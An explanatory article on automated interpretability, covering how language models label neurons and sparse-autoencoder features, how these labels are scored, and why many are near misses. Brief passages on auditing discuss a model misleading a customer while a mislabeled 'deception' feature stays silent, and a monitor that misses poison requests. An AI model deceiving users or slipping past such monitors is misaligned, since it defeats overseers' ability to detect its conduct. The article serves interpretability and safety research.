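# Faithfulness of automatically generated explanations of neural features

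## Neurons, features and how a language model is asked to explain them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. The describing model reads passages of text that made a given part active and writes a short label for that part, such as "legal terms and court case references". OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, and researchers have since used it to label millions of parts in several models. A label is faithful when it is true of the part it describes. Many labels fall slightly short because they name a different condition from the one that makes the part active, even though they fit most of the text that anyone has checked. For example, a part that responds only to armies in retreat might be labeled "words for going back".

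### Neurons and their activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers that encodes the token and the text before it, and outputs a single number, its activation on that token. A neuron is said to fire when its activation is clearly above zero. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model on which the method was first used, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

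A neuron gives one number per token, so anyone can run a large body of text through the model, find where the neuron fired most strongly and guess what those places have in common. This is easy for some neurons, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

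### Sparse autoencoders

A possible cause of such mixtures is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons, so each property occupies a direction, a particular blend of many neurons, and the blends overlap. The direction would then be a better thing to describe than the neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes the list of activations **x** at one point in the model and rewrites it:

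$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{c}+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The left half is the encoder. For each of the *F* entries in a dictionary, it computes a number $f_i$ from learned weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The right half is the decoder, which rebuilds the original activations as a constant **c** plus a sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its $f_i$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, in the simplest form $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The penalty drives almost all of the $f_i$ to zero on any one token, which is what "sparse" means.

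Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and $f_i$ is its activation. They also use the word for the property of the text that the entry is supposed to track, but training doesn't guarantee that the two match. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular structure. When explaining neurons and SAE features, researchers can treat both as units, because each gives one number per token and the same procedure can describe either.

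Early evidence strongly favored SAE features over neurons. Bricken and colleagues had one author rate 162 neurons and features for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median for features, which the rater judged separately at each level of activation, was 12. There was only one rater, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to personal taste.

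Switching from neurons to features greatly increased the number of items to explain. That study turned 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. At five minutes each, one person would need about 500 years of full-time work to label those. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

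### Explaining one feature, step by step

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of a human reader to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025, first circulated in 2024) extended the procedure to large numbers of SAE features. They illustrate it with a real feature, which makes the steps easier to follow.

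Researchers first run text through the model and record the unit's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's own training data. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, mostly web text.

Next, researchers choose which text to show the language model. The original method uses the five excerpts that contain the unit's highest activations. Paulo and colleagues show 40 shorter passages and prefer to draw them from the whole range of activation strengths. For the example feature, the passages include "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

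These passages go into a prompt for the explainer, the language model that writes the description. Bills and colleagues listed each token on its own line with its activation beside it. Lee and colleagues found that this layout takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard for a person to follow. Later prompts mostly leave the passage whole and put markers around the active words. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to give one concise description of the common pattern and not to list alternatives, and they allow it to ignore uninformative examples. For this feature, the explainer wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return", and also mentioned reversals and shifts of position.

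A second model call, the scorer, then receives the description and some new passages, but not where the unit fired. In the illustration, it accepts the passage "We needed to go back to", one about the term "regression", and one about game species that "were driven" somewhere. It rejects passages about a baritone and about students. The last step compares these answers with the recorded activations.

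Every activating passage quoted here is about going back, but the description also covers movement and change in general. A passage about a baritone can't show whether the feature also fires on "marched forward", so the result depends heavily on which passages the scorer gets and how its answers are turned into a score.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues used simulation. The scorer predicts the unit's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens *t*:

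$$r=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Take a six-token sentence, invented activations and two rival descriptions:

| | She | wanted | to | go | back | home | Score |
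|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "words for going back" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "returning home" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.46 |

Only the shape counts: halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged.

Units fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity. The usual remedy is top-and-random sampling, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes as five of the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly plus five random ones. Scores on GPT-2 XL were modest, averaging 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. OpenAI's summary of its paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, adds that most of these well-explained neurons "are not very interesting".

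Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, soon applied the same score to SAE features. They list the first five entries of one dictionary, unselected, which gives a fair idea of typical output. Among these, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no relation. The SAE features still scored higher than neurons on average, though by less in later layers.

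Paulo and colleagues argued that simulation puts the effort in the wrong place. An SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so most of what there is to know about it is whether it fires, and a good description should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Their detection score tests exactly this. The scorer reads whole passages and answers, for each, whether the unit fires anywhere in it. Balanced accuracy turns the answers into a score:

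$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{firing passages accepted}}{\text{all firing passages}}+\frac{\text{silent passages rejected}}{\text{all silent passages}}\right)$$

Suppose the scorer accepts 80 of 100 firing passages and rejects 90 of 100 silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, and guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when there are as many firing passages as silent ones, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, but the two can differ otherwise. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. If the feature is silent on all ten, a scorer that answers "no" every time gets 71% of the passages right, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Other groups report a related measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a firing passage ranks above a silent one, so detection scores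 from different papers are not always directly comparable.

Fuzzing applies the same test to individual words. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked, either those on which the unit fired or others, and judges whether every marked token fits the description. One example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt concerns the tight end, a position in American football. A passage with "tight end" marked is correct, but a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked is wrong, even though its subject is football. The metric is again balanced accuracy, so a scorer that accepts 9 of 10 correct markings and rejects 6 of 10 wrong ones gets (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

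The same description can score well by one method and poorly by another. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but the label did not help it pick out the right passages because such verbs appear in nearly any text. Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator has to predict which parts of the address are active. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores correlated more closely with simulation scores (a rank correlation of 0.75) than detection scores did (0.44). Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

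The newer scores, detection and fuzzing, became popular because they cost less than simulation. With the open model Llama 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate $588 per 100,000 features for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation, depending on how the simulator gives its predictions. For a dictionary of 34 million features, detection would cost about $200,000, while simulation could cost more than $6 million. Writing the descriptions is far cheaper than checking them, at around $200 per million, which partly explains why the checks are often limited.

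### What the descriptions are for

The most direct use of automatic explanations is as an index. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, attaches automatic labels to them so that people can search for a topic and find features that seem related to it. One feature of GPT-2 Small has labels from two explainers. One explainer labeled it "keywords related to film directors and movie characters", and the other labeled it as references to specific individuals, particularly filmmakers. If the feature also fires on novelists, the second label is more accurate, and a researcher who relied on the first would look for the feature in the wrong places.

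Researchers also use descriptions to compare SAEs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) call the descriptions' scores the main tool for judging how interpretable an SAE's features are. A design is considered better if its features get higher-scoring descriptions, so errors that the scores miss can influence which SAEs people build. High scores can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

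Inaccurate explanations matter most in auditing, where people look inside a model for signs of behaviour that its outputs might hide. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they connect with deception, power-seeking, flattery and security holes in code. They also warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" in fact fires on discussions of deceit. It will fire on a crime novel but may stay at zero while the model misleads a customer, and an auditor who relies on the label will be falsely reassured.

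## What a faithful explanation is, and the ways to miss narrowly

An explanation of a unit is faithful if it is true of that unit over a stated range of inputs and for a stated kind of claim. The range matters because a unit may respond to one thing in news articles and to something else in computer code. The kind of claim matters because a description can concern what makes the unit fire or how its firing affects the model's output. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reserves "faithfulness" for effects on the output and uses other terms for how well a description fits the firing. Here "faithfulness" covers both, but most of what follows concerns firing.

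### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

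Plausible labels for units are easy to produce. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that people can find a convincing pattern in the examples that most strongly activate an arbitrarily chosen direction. They also cite a 2021 experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. They therefore want researchers to treat every description as a hypothesis until it has passed a test.

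Explanations of a model's reasoning are hard to test because nobody can observe the reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, with different indirect measures giving different results. Descriptions of when a unit fires are easier to test. Anyone with access to the model can feed it any text and read off the unit's exact activation, so a description can be checked on every input that someone thinks to try.

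### Firing on all and only the right inputs

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* turns this into a formal claim. A description $E$ stands for a set of strings, $S_E$. To say that $E$ explains a unit $a$ on a collection of test inputs $Q$ is to say that the unit fires on all the strings in the set and on no others:

$$\text{for every } q\in Q:\qquad a(q)>0 \iff q\in S_E$$

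The description "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also for "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other phrases. A tester therefore works with a finite part of the set and adds strings from outside it, such as "pizza" or "$5.75". The claim can fail in two ways. The unit may stay silent on "2001", which the description covers, or it may fire on "pizza", which the description doesn't cover. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of failure:

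$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{inputs covered by } E \text{ on which } a \text{ fires}}{\text{all inputs covered by } E},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{inputs covered by } E \text{ on which } a \text{ fires}}{\text{all inputs on which } a \text{ fires}}$$

Low precision means that the description is too broad, and low recall means that it is too narrow.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary unit in an image model that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three. The table adds a third measure, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pictures that the explanation covers and the unit fires on by the number that the explanation covers, the unit fires on, or both.

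| Description | Pictures covered | Covered and firing | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

"Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, and "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, but only "pet" has a perfect IoU. These values all depend on which pictures are used. In a collection of 97 pets and three wild animals, "animal" would have a precision of 0.97.

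### Strength, range and wording

The formal claim reduces each activation to yes or no, so a unit that reaches 0.1 on one word and 9 on another counts as firing on both. Oikarinen and colleagues define an explanation more broadly, as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. Under this definition, an explanation should also capture how strongly the unit fires, but ordinary descriptions rarely do. A tester can't tell from "words for going back" whether "retreat" should produce a 4 or an 8, and so has to pick a threshold or let a scorer guess.

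Neither definition fixes the range of inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make it explicit. They treat a human concept $C$ and the unit's firing region $\theta$ as two sets of inputs, and measure the mismatch as the probability that a random input belongs to exactly one of them:

$$e=\mu\big((C\setminus\theta)\cup(\theta\setminus C)\big)$$

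Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over inputs, and changing it can change whether an explanation counts as faithful. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a mismatch over the data from one over the whole space of possible activations, which includes regions where no data fall. A small mismatch over the data does not guarantee a small one over the whole space.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines faithfulness for explanations of whole models. An explanation is faithful over a given data distribution to the extent that the activations it predicts match the model's own at every layer. Matching the final outputs isn't enough, because two programs can sort the same list correctly by different steps. By this standard, a true description of when one unit fires is only part of an explanation, since it doesn't cover how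 the earlier layers produce the activation.

Ambiguous wording causes problems even when everyone agrees on the inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* quotes one of GPT-4's labels for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader can't tell whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the labels in that collection contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include pasta, mozzarella or both. Such a label has no definite precision or recall until someone settles the wording.

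One remedy is to restrict the explainer's language. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had the explainer write in a small notation inspired by the search patterns that programmers use. Its basic elements match an exact string, the forms of a word or a field of meaning, and others add context or sequence. The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common methods. The notation leaves out phrases such as "specifically" and "related to", but some vagueness remains, since someone still has to decide whether "blond" belongs to the field of color.

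### Different descriptions that fit the same evidence

"Dog or cat" and "pet" fit the six pictures equally well. A picture of a hamster would distinguish them, but the set doesn't include one. However many inputs we observe, two descriptions can agree on all of them and disagree on others. Philosophers call this underdetermination. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Only text that mentions 2001 can reveal the mistake, and such text is rare in a large collection.

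Testing an explanation on held-out data exposes its errors only if that data includes cases the explanation gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on tokens sorted by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it, and a language model wrote rules for what these units respond to. The rule for the letter b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

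The choice of sample also changed which description looked best. On a held-out sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, all the descriptions compared scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The balanced sample made a broad description look good because it contained few of the tokens that the description wrongly covered.

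Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on their answers to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Two of them bear on near misses. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data. A near miss is accurate, but it stops being fruitful once the new data include cases that meet either the condition it states or the one the feature responds to, but not both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that new data can be more of the same, or can come from a deliberate search for observations that would refute the explanation. The second kind is the more demanding test.

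Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation has it when any small edit makes the following quantity worse, where $k(E)$ is a measure of the explanation's complexity:

$$hv(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

The idea behind the formula is that nobody should be able to adjust a good explanation to fit whatever turns up. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" fails this test because "related" can be read to include pasta if the unit fires on it and to exclude pasta if it doesn't. Vague labels therefore pass many tests, but passing is weak evidence when hardly any result could have counted against the label.

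The formula can also favor a description that is only nearly right. Puri and colleagues found an SAE feature that was labeled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". If every use of "belt" in the evidence occurs in that expression, the two descriptions fit equally well, and the wrong one is shorter. Choosing the simpler description is reasonable when the evidence doesn't yet distinguish them, but it can't replace testing the feature on a sentence about a leather belt. When Puri and colleagues had a language model write new passages from the label, the passages did not reliably activate the feature.

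### Kinds of near miss

"Belt" is too broad, and so is "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", a label for a neuron in GPT-2 XL. The neuron fired on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview". A description that is too broad fits some inputs that don't activate the neuron, so a tester has to look for those inputs.

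The natural label for a letter unit, such as "starts with b", is too narrow. In the most common case, the unit fired on about 97% of the tokens that start with its letter, so the label's precision is high. But the tokens it fired on outnumbered those that start with the letter by 2.7 to 1, so the label's recall is a little over a third. The unit for b, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that these units respond to something like "the letter near the start", and that only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter gave a unit that matched its letter. A description can also be too broad and too narrow at once. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

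Some descriptions name a property that usually occurs together with the real trigger. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier studies had interpreted as features for reasoning. Reasoning passages also contain characteristic words such as "wait" and "but". When the researchers inserted a few of the tokens most associated with a feature into text without any reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and data. Other features stopped firing when a paraphrase changed the words of a reasoning passage but kept its meaning. For such features, "reasoning" describes the kind of text in which the trigger usually appears.

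A polysemantic unit has several triggers, and a description of it can easily name only one. Puri and colleagues show an SAE feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. They accept a description that lists every trigger, however unrelated. An explainer can't write such a description if it is told to give one concise pattern and no alternatives, as Paulo and colleagues instruct theirs.

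Other labels describe the right subject at the wrong level of abstraction. Boggust and colleagues distinguish three levels with the word "color". A unit may respond to that exact string, to forms of the word such as "colors" and "coloring", or to the meaning, in which case "red" and "blue" should activate it too. An ordinary label for one feature described the sequence 54 as representing a year, a time or some other number often associated with events. Their notation reduces this to the string "54". If the shorter version is right, the feature should also fire on a 54 in a product code, which a reader of the longer label wouldn't expect.

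Finally, a description may correctly state what activates a unit whose main role is its effect on later computation. Such a description is true, but it becomes a near miss when someone reads it as an account of what the unit causes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* points out that a neuron in the first layer may detect a number while a neuron in a middle layer compares two numbers, and "numerical values" would fit the firing of both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recommends describing a feature by its output if the purpose is steering, which means changing a model's behavior by amplifying the feature. In that paper, output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based descriptions of the same feature, and the two together sometimes gave a meaning that neither had alone.

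### From the network to the unit, and from the unit to words

An SAE feature is itself an approximation, so an explanation can go wrong in two places. The learned unit may not match what the network represents, and the description may not match what the unit responds to. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers the network's structure, whether a description predicts a feature's activations, whether the model uses the feature, and whether the feature is useful for a task. Success on one of these doesn't imply success on another.

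The unit for the letter s in one of Zhang and colleagues' SAEs shows the first gap. It did not fire on 682 test tokens that begin with s. For 486 of them, a simple classifier could still read the first letter from the model's activations, and other units in the dictionary carried that information. A single unit for the sequence "st" accounted for 306 of these. That unit fires on "stasis" but also on "estanding". A perfectly faithful description of the s unit would therefore list the tokens it misses. Someone who assumed that the model had not represented an s because the unit did not fire would be wrong.

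Training can produce this gap systematically. Ma and colleagues model the activations on a reasoning passage as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector spread over $m$ other directions. It represents the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. In this model the sparsity penalty, with strength $\lambda$, reduces the size of every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that are smaller than that. The coefficients of the second part have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so they shrink as the number of directions grows. Take $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $m=100$. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The others are typically around 0.1, and about 99% of them disappear. What survives is mostly the cue, even though the dictionary in this model is perfect. Real SAEs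 also have to learn their dictionary, so the calculation shows how a unit could end up tracking "wait" and doesn't prove that this is the usual cause.

The second gap can remain even when the explainer makes no mistake. Zhang and colleagues regard the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, a unit looks polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. If no short phrase describes that set exactly, even a better explainer can only choose the closest one.

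### When an approximate description is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two must disagree on some inputs. Every method therefore has counterexamples, and a standard that every method fails can't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, and for a way to decide when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and leaves the choice of measure to the situation.

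This is right for many purposes. Someone searching an index for features about cinema loses little if a feature labeled "film directors" also fires on producers. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can still be useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong.

A single score doesn't show where a label's errors are. Suppose a label covers 95% of the passages on which a unit fires. If the other 5% are a random mixture, the label will serve almost any purpose. But if the label is "questions about medicine" and the other 5% are all requests for help with poisons, it will still work in an index but will mislead anyone who monitors the model for dangerous requests. Near misses tend to have errors concentrated like this, in particular kinds of input. Those inputs were probably rare in the explainer's evidence, since otherwise it would have written a different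 label. A high score on similar evidence is therefore least informative about them.

An approximate explanation is acceptable when someone has measured its faithfulness on the inputs that matter for its use. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, and *Causal Abstraction* notes that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation in some regions and a much less faithful one in others. For example, an auditor who relies on a feature's "deception" label needs it to be highly faithful on conversations in which the model itself misleads someone, but can tolerate low faithfulness on crime novels.

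## How the evidence given to the explainer leads it to a near miss

A capable explainer can read accurate evidence and still write a wrong description. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of SAE features written by several language models and, for 100 features, by people. The median fuzzing score was 0.75 for people, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.76 for Llama 70B. Only the much smaller Llama 8B was clearly behind, at 0.70. Giving the explainer more examples of the same kind also helped little. Going from 10 to 40 examples raised the median from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 gave 0.75. Puri and colleagues found similarly small gains between 5 and 50 examples. If neither a more capable explainer nor more examples helps much, the problem probably lies in which examples the explainer gets and what they leave out.

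### Only the strongest examples

The original method uses the five top excerpts, which are a tiny and unusual part of the unit's activity. They often look alike, which makes a description easy to write. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes Bricken and colleagues' warning that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the top examples leave out in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. Let $I_k(x)$ be the change on image $x$ when neuron $k$ is off, and rank the $N$ images from the strongest activation to the weakest. The share of the neuron's impact that falls on the top fraction $\beta$ of images is

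$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|I_k(x_j)|}$$

| Images included, strongest first | Average share of a neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 matters nearly nine times as much as an average one, but 15 images are so few that they account for almost none of what the neuron does.

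Weaker activations can also have a different meaning from the strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the same network fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. Neuron 140 fires on birds at all activation levels, but on different kinds of bird at different levels. A description based on the top images would miss the dogs and name too few kinds of bird. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models, where suppressing only the range of activations associated with a concept did less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron.

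The typical near miss is an explanation that is too narrow. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues gave an explainer the examples that activated it most strongly, and the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they gave it examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it added enthusiasts ("buffs") and the television series about Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. These words have little in common except the letters "buff", so even the better description may be an indirect account of a spelling pattern.

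The obvious remedy is to sample examples across activation strengths. Suppose a second trigger causes 10% of a unit's firing but never produces the strongest activations. The top examples will never include it, but 40 examples drawn at random from all the firing have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of including it at least once. The measured gain is modest. Examples from all strengths gave a median fuzzing score of 0.77, against 0.73 for top examples, and a detection score of 0.74 against 0.72. A third score, which compares the description with each passage using a text-embedding model, was slightly higher for the top examples.

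A wider sample can also hide a pattern that the top examples show clearly. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely above guessing. Mixing the two kinds of examples is a sensible compromise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

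Explanations get worse when the examples are chosen to activate the feature even more strongly. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates text to activate a feature as strongly as possible. For 31% of 512 features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in ten million tokens of real text. Explainers still wrote worse descriptions from the generated texts, which the paper calls "specific but narrow", than from ordinary passages.

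### No examples of silence

Most explainers are given only text on which the unit fires. Suppose a unit responds to property A, and 95% of texts with A also have property B. The probability that all the examples have B is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for ten independent examples and about 0.36 for twenty. When all the examples have B, they contain no evidence against the description "B".

| Share of A texts that also have B | 10 examples all have B | 20 examples | 40 examples |
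|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

If 95% of a feature's activating examples fit a near-miss description, it takes 59 examples to bring the probability that all of them fit below 0.05. Top examples often resemble one another and so aren't independent, which means that even more may be needed. Even if one example doesn't fit, the explainer may still give the near-miss description, since its instructions may allow it to ignore examples that seem uninformative.

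The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used shows the problem on a small scale. It demonstrates the task with three passages containing "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the sample answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". If half of all idioms appeared in positive text, three random ones would all do so one time in eight, so the passages are weak evidence for the part about sentiment. A fourth example with a gloomy idiom could have refuted it.

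Activating examples contain an indirect clue. The feature labeled "belt", for example, responds to "under someone's belt". If one in five uses of "belt" occurs in that expression, the chance that ten random uses all do is about one in ten million. An explainer that detected this coincidence could find the right answer without any passages where the feature is inactive. But it would first have to identify the expression and have a rough estimate of how often the word is used that way elsewhere.

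When B is more common than A, the description is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature for the programming language Dart, which Neuronpedia labels as related to web development instructions. Passages that a model wrote from this label did not activate the feature at all. The activating examples can't expose the mistake because Dart code may well fit the label. Exposing it takes text that fits the label but doesn't involve Dart, such as a JavaScript tutorial.

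An early remedy was to also show the explainer passages that don't activate the feature. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studied scientific papers, the explainer first lists what the activating texts have in common, then removes anything that also appears in the non-activating ones. This works well for common properties. When all the texts come from papers on one subject, for example, almost any non-activating passage rules out that subject as the explanation.

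Random silent passages are much less useful when B is rare. If one passage in a thousand has B, a random sample of 100 will have none about 90% of the time. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, because the word will seldom appear in them. The explainer needs hard negatives, which resemble the activating passages or fit the likely description but leave the unit silent. They can be found among passages that activate a feature with a similar direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses such passages, but only to test descriptions after the explainer has written them.

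Some exceptions are visible only in hard negatives. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "station", "static", "Stanford" and apparently every other word beginning with "sta" except "state", which activates a second feature. A reader who sees only the first feature's activating examples has no reason to mention the exception. An expert found it by comparing the two features' examples.

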